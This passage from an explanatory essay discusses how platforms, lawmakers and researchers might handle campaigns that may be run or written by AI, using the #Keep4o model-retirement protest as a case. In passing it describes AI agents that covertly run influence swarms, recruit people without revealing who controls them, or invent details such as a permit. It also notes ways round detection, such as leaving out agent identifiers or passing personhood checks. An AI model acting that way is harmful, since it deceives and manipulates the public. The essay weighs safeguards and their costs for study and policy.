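Supporters of AI interests would be especially likely to be falsely accused. People who love a chatbot are likely to use it to write about why they love it, so many of #Keep4o's sincere supporters could have posted text from the same model. A detector that looks for such text would flag the campaign because of the attachment that led people to join. It would also tend to flag people who rely on AI to write in a second language or because of a disability.

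A company that calls a campaign artificial may also have something to gain. If customers campaigned against OpenAI's decision to retire a model, OpenAI would have some of the best evidence about whether its models had written the customers' appeals, but it would also benefit if the public dismissed the campaign as artificial. An outside reviewer would need to see the evidence before anyone could trust the accusation.

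Opponents could exploit the confusion too. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may falsely accuse real individuals of being bots to discredit them, and that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust. Even a false rumour that some of Dana's fellow protesters did not exist could keep her at home.

### Responses short of removal

Platforms could respond in proportion to what they know and to how much influence a campaign has. Co-ordinated accounts do not always have much influence. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, found that such accounts had little effect on how posts spread during Britain's 2019 election. In a separate set of state-backed campaigns, several were at least as well placed to spread messages as the most central accounts in their networks.

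The mildest response is to label suspect posts. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would mark posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. These labels could be wrong as often as the tests behind them, and operators could submit false reports to get their opponents labelled. Identifying an account as AI might also change little, since a chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment lost influence only when people also saw its instructions. A more useful label for a campaign might therefore read "An AI agent runs this account for [company name]".

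Platforms could also ask one adult to prove their identity privately and accept responsibility before a group raises money or invites people to a protest. Members could then hold that person to account if the organiser had invented a permit. But the records would put activists in danger if a hostile government obtained them, so a platform might require verification only for large sums or offer it as an optional badge.

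Proof of personhood requires less information. A trusted body confirms that someone is a real person and issues a credential, which the person can use without revealing a name. If each person can get only one, nobody can easily invent ten thousand supporters. Schroeder and colleagues recommend developing such systems but note that millions of people lack identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. The credential also wouldn't show who wrote a message, so a user with a spiral persona could pass the check and then post whatever the persona wrote.

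Agent identifiers are codes that would let platforms trace an AI agent to the person or company responsible for it. An honest AI organiser could use its identifier to show members who controlled it. But an account without an identifier would not necessarily be human, because people who run open models could leave the code out.

Companies could also share evidence, with one reporting a suspicious payment, another a cluster of accounts and a third the model behind them. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would set standards for evidence and publish verified incidents. Common standards would help because platforms have judged the same campaign differently. Mannocci and colleagues note that Google and Twitter treated the Spamouflage campaign as an influence operation, while Reddit considered its posts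 low-quality and one-sided but not against the rules.

Sharing data would also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flagged a group and passed on its name, the group could lose its forum, event page and donations in the same week. The companies would need to share their evidence as well as their conclusions, and correct one another's records. Schroeder and colleagues add that platforms should promptly disclose when they flag an account, so that its owner can challenge the decision.

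### What the law requires

The European Union's rules are broader. Since August 2026, its AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An AI agent that wrote to strangers in Europe to recruit them would usually have to reveal that it was an AI, but this rule would not require it to reveal who set its goal.

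The Act also requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. It exempts text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. This exemption would probably cover a supporter who posts a chatbot's draft about a favourite model.

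A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to elections and public debate. They must also consider how fake or automated accounts contribute to those risks. When a platform restricts an account, it must normally give the owner reasons and a way to appeal. A sincere group that lost its page in Europe would therefore have a legal way to challenge the decision.

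The United States has no general federal law that requires AI systems to identify themselves or platforms to assess such risks. Some states have narrower rules. California's bot law, in force since 2019, bans people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote in an election. As originally passed, it would probably not cover a bot that asked people to protest against a model's retirement. California and New York also require companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human, at least in some circumstances. The First Amendment limits how far American governments can restrict anonymous political speech.

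### Can outsiders still check?

Independent researchers need data to check platforms' accusations, and they have less of it than they once did. In October 2018, Twitter began publishing archives of the accounts it had removed, and Schoch and colleagues relied on them. The releases stopped after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. In 2023, Twitter ended the free access that researchers had used to collect tweets. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 and now offers approved researchers a more restricted library.

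Mannocci and colleagues expect the shortage of data to get worse. Most of the studies they surveyed used Twitter, so researchers know least about platforms where they never had similar access.

Companies still announce some takedowns. OpenAI and Anthropic publish case studies of operations they find among their own users, but these rarely include data outsiders could use to repeat the analysis. Meta's August 2026 announcement about campaigns that used AI contained even less that outsiders could check.

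European law, by contrast, is expanding researchers' access to platform data. Since October 2025, officially vetted researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks in the EU. That December, the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The United States has no equivalent right of access.

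Researchers with this kind of access could study what happens to the real members after a takedown. Public reports usually give the number of accounts removed and how many followers they had. A platform could also check six months later how many of the remaining members still talk to one another, hold events or ask for the same thing. If the platform had told these members what it found and most of them carried on anyway, that would be good evidence that the movement was theirs.
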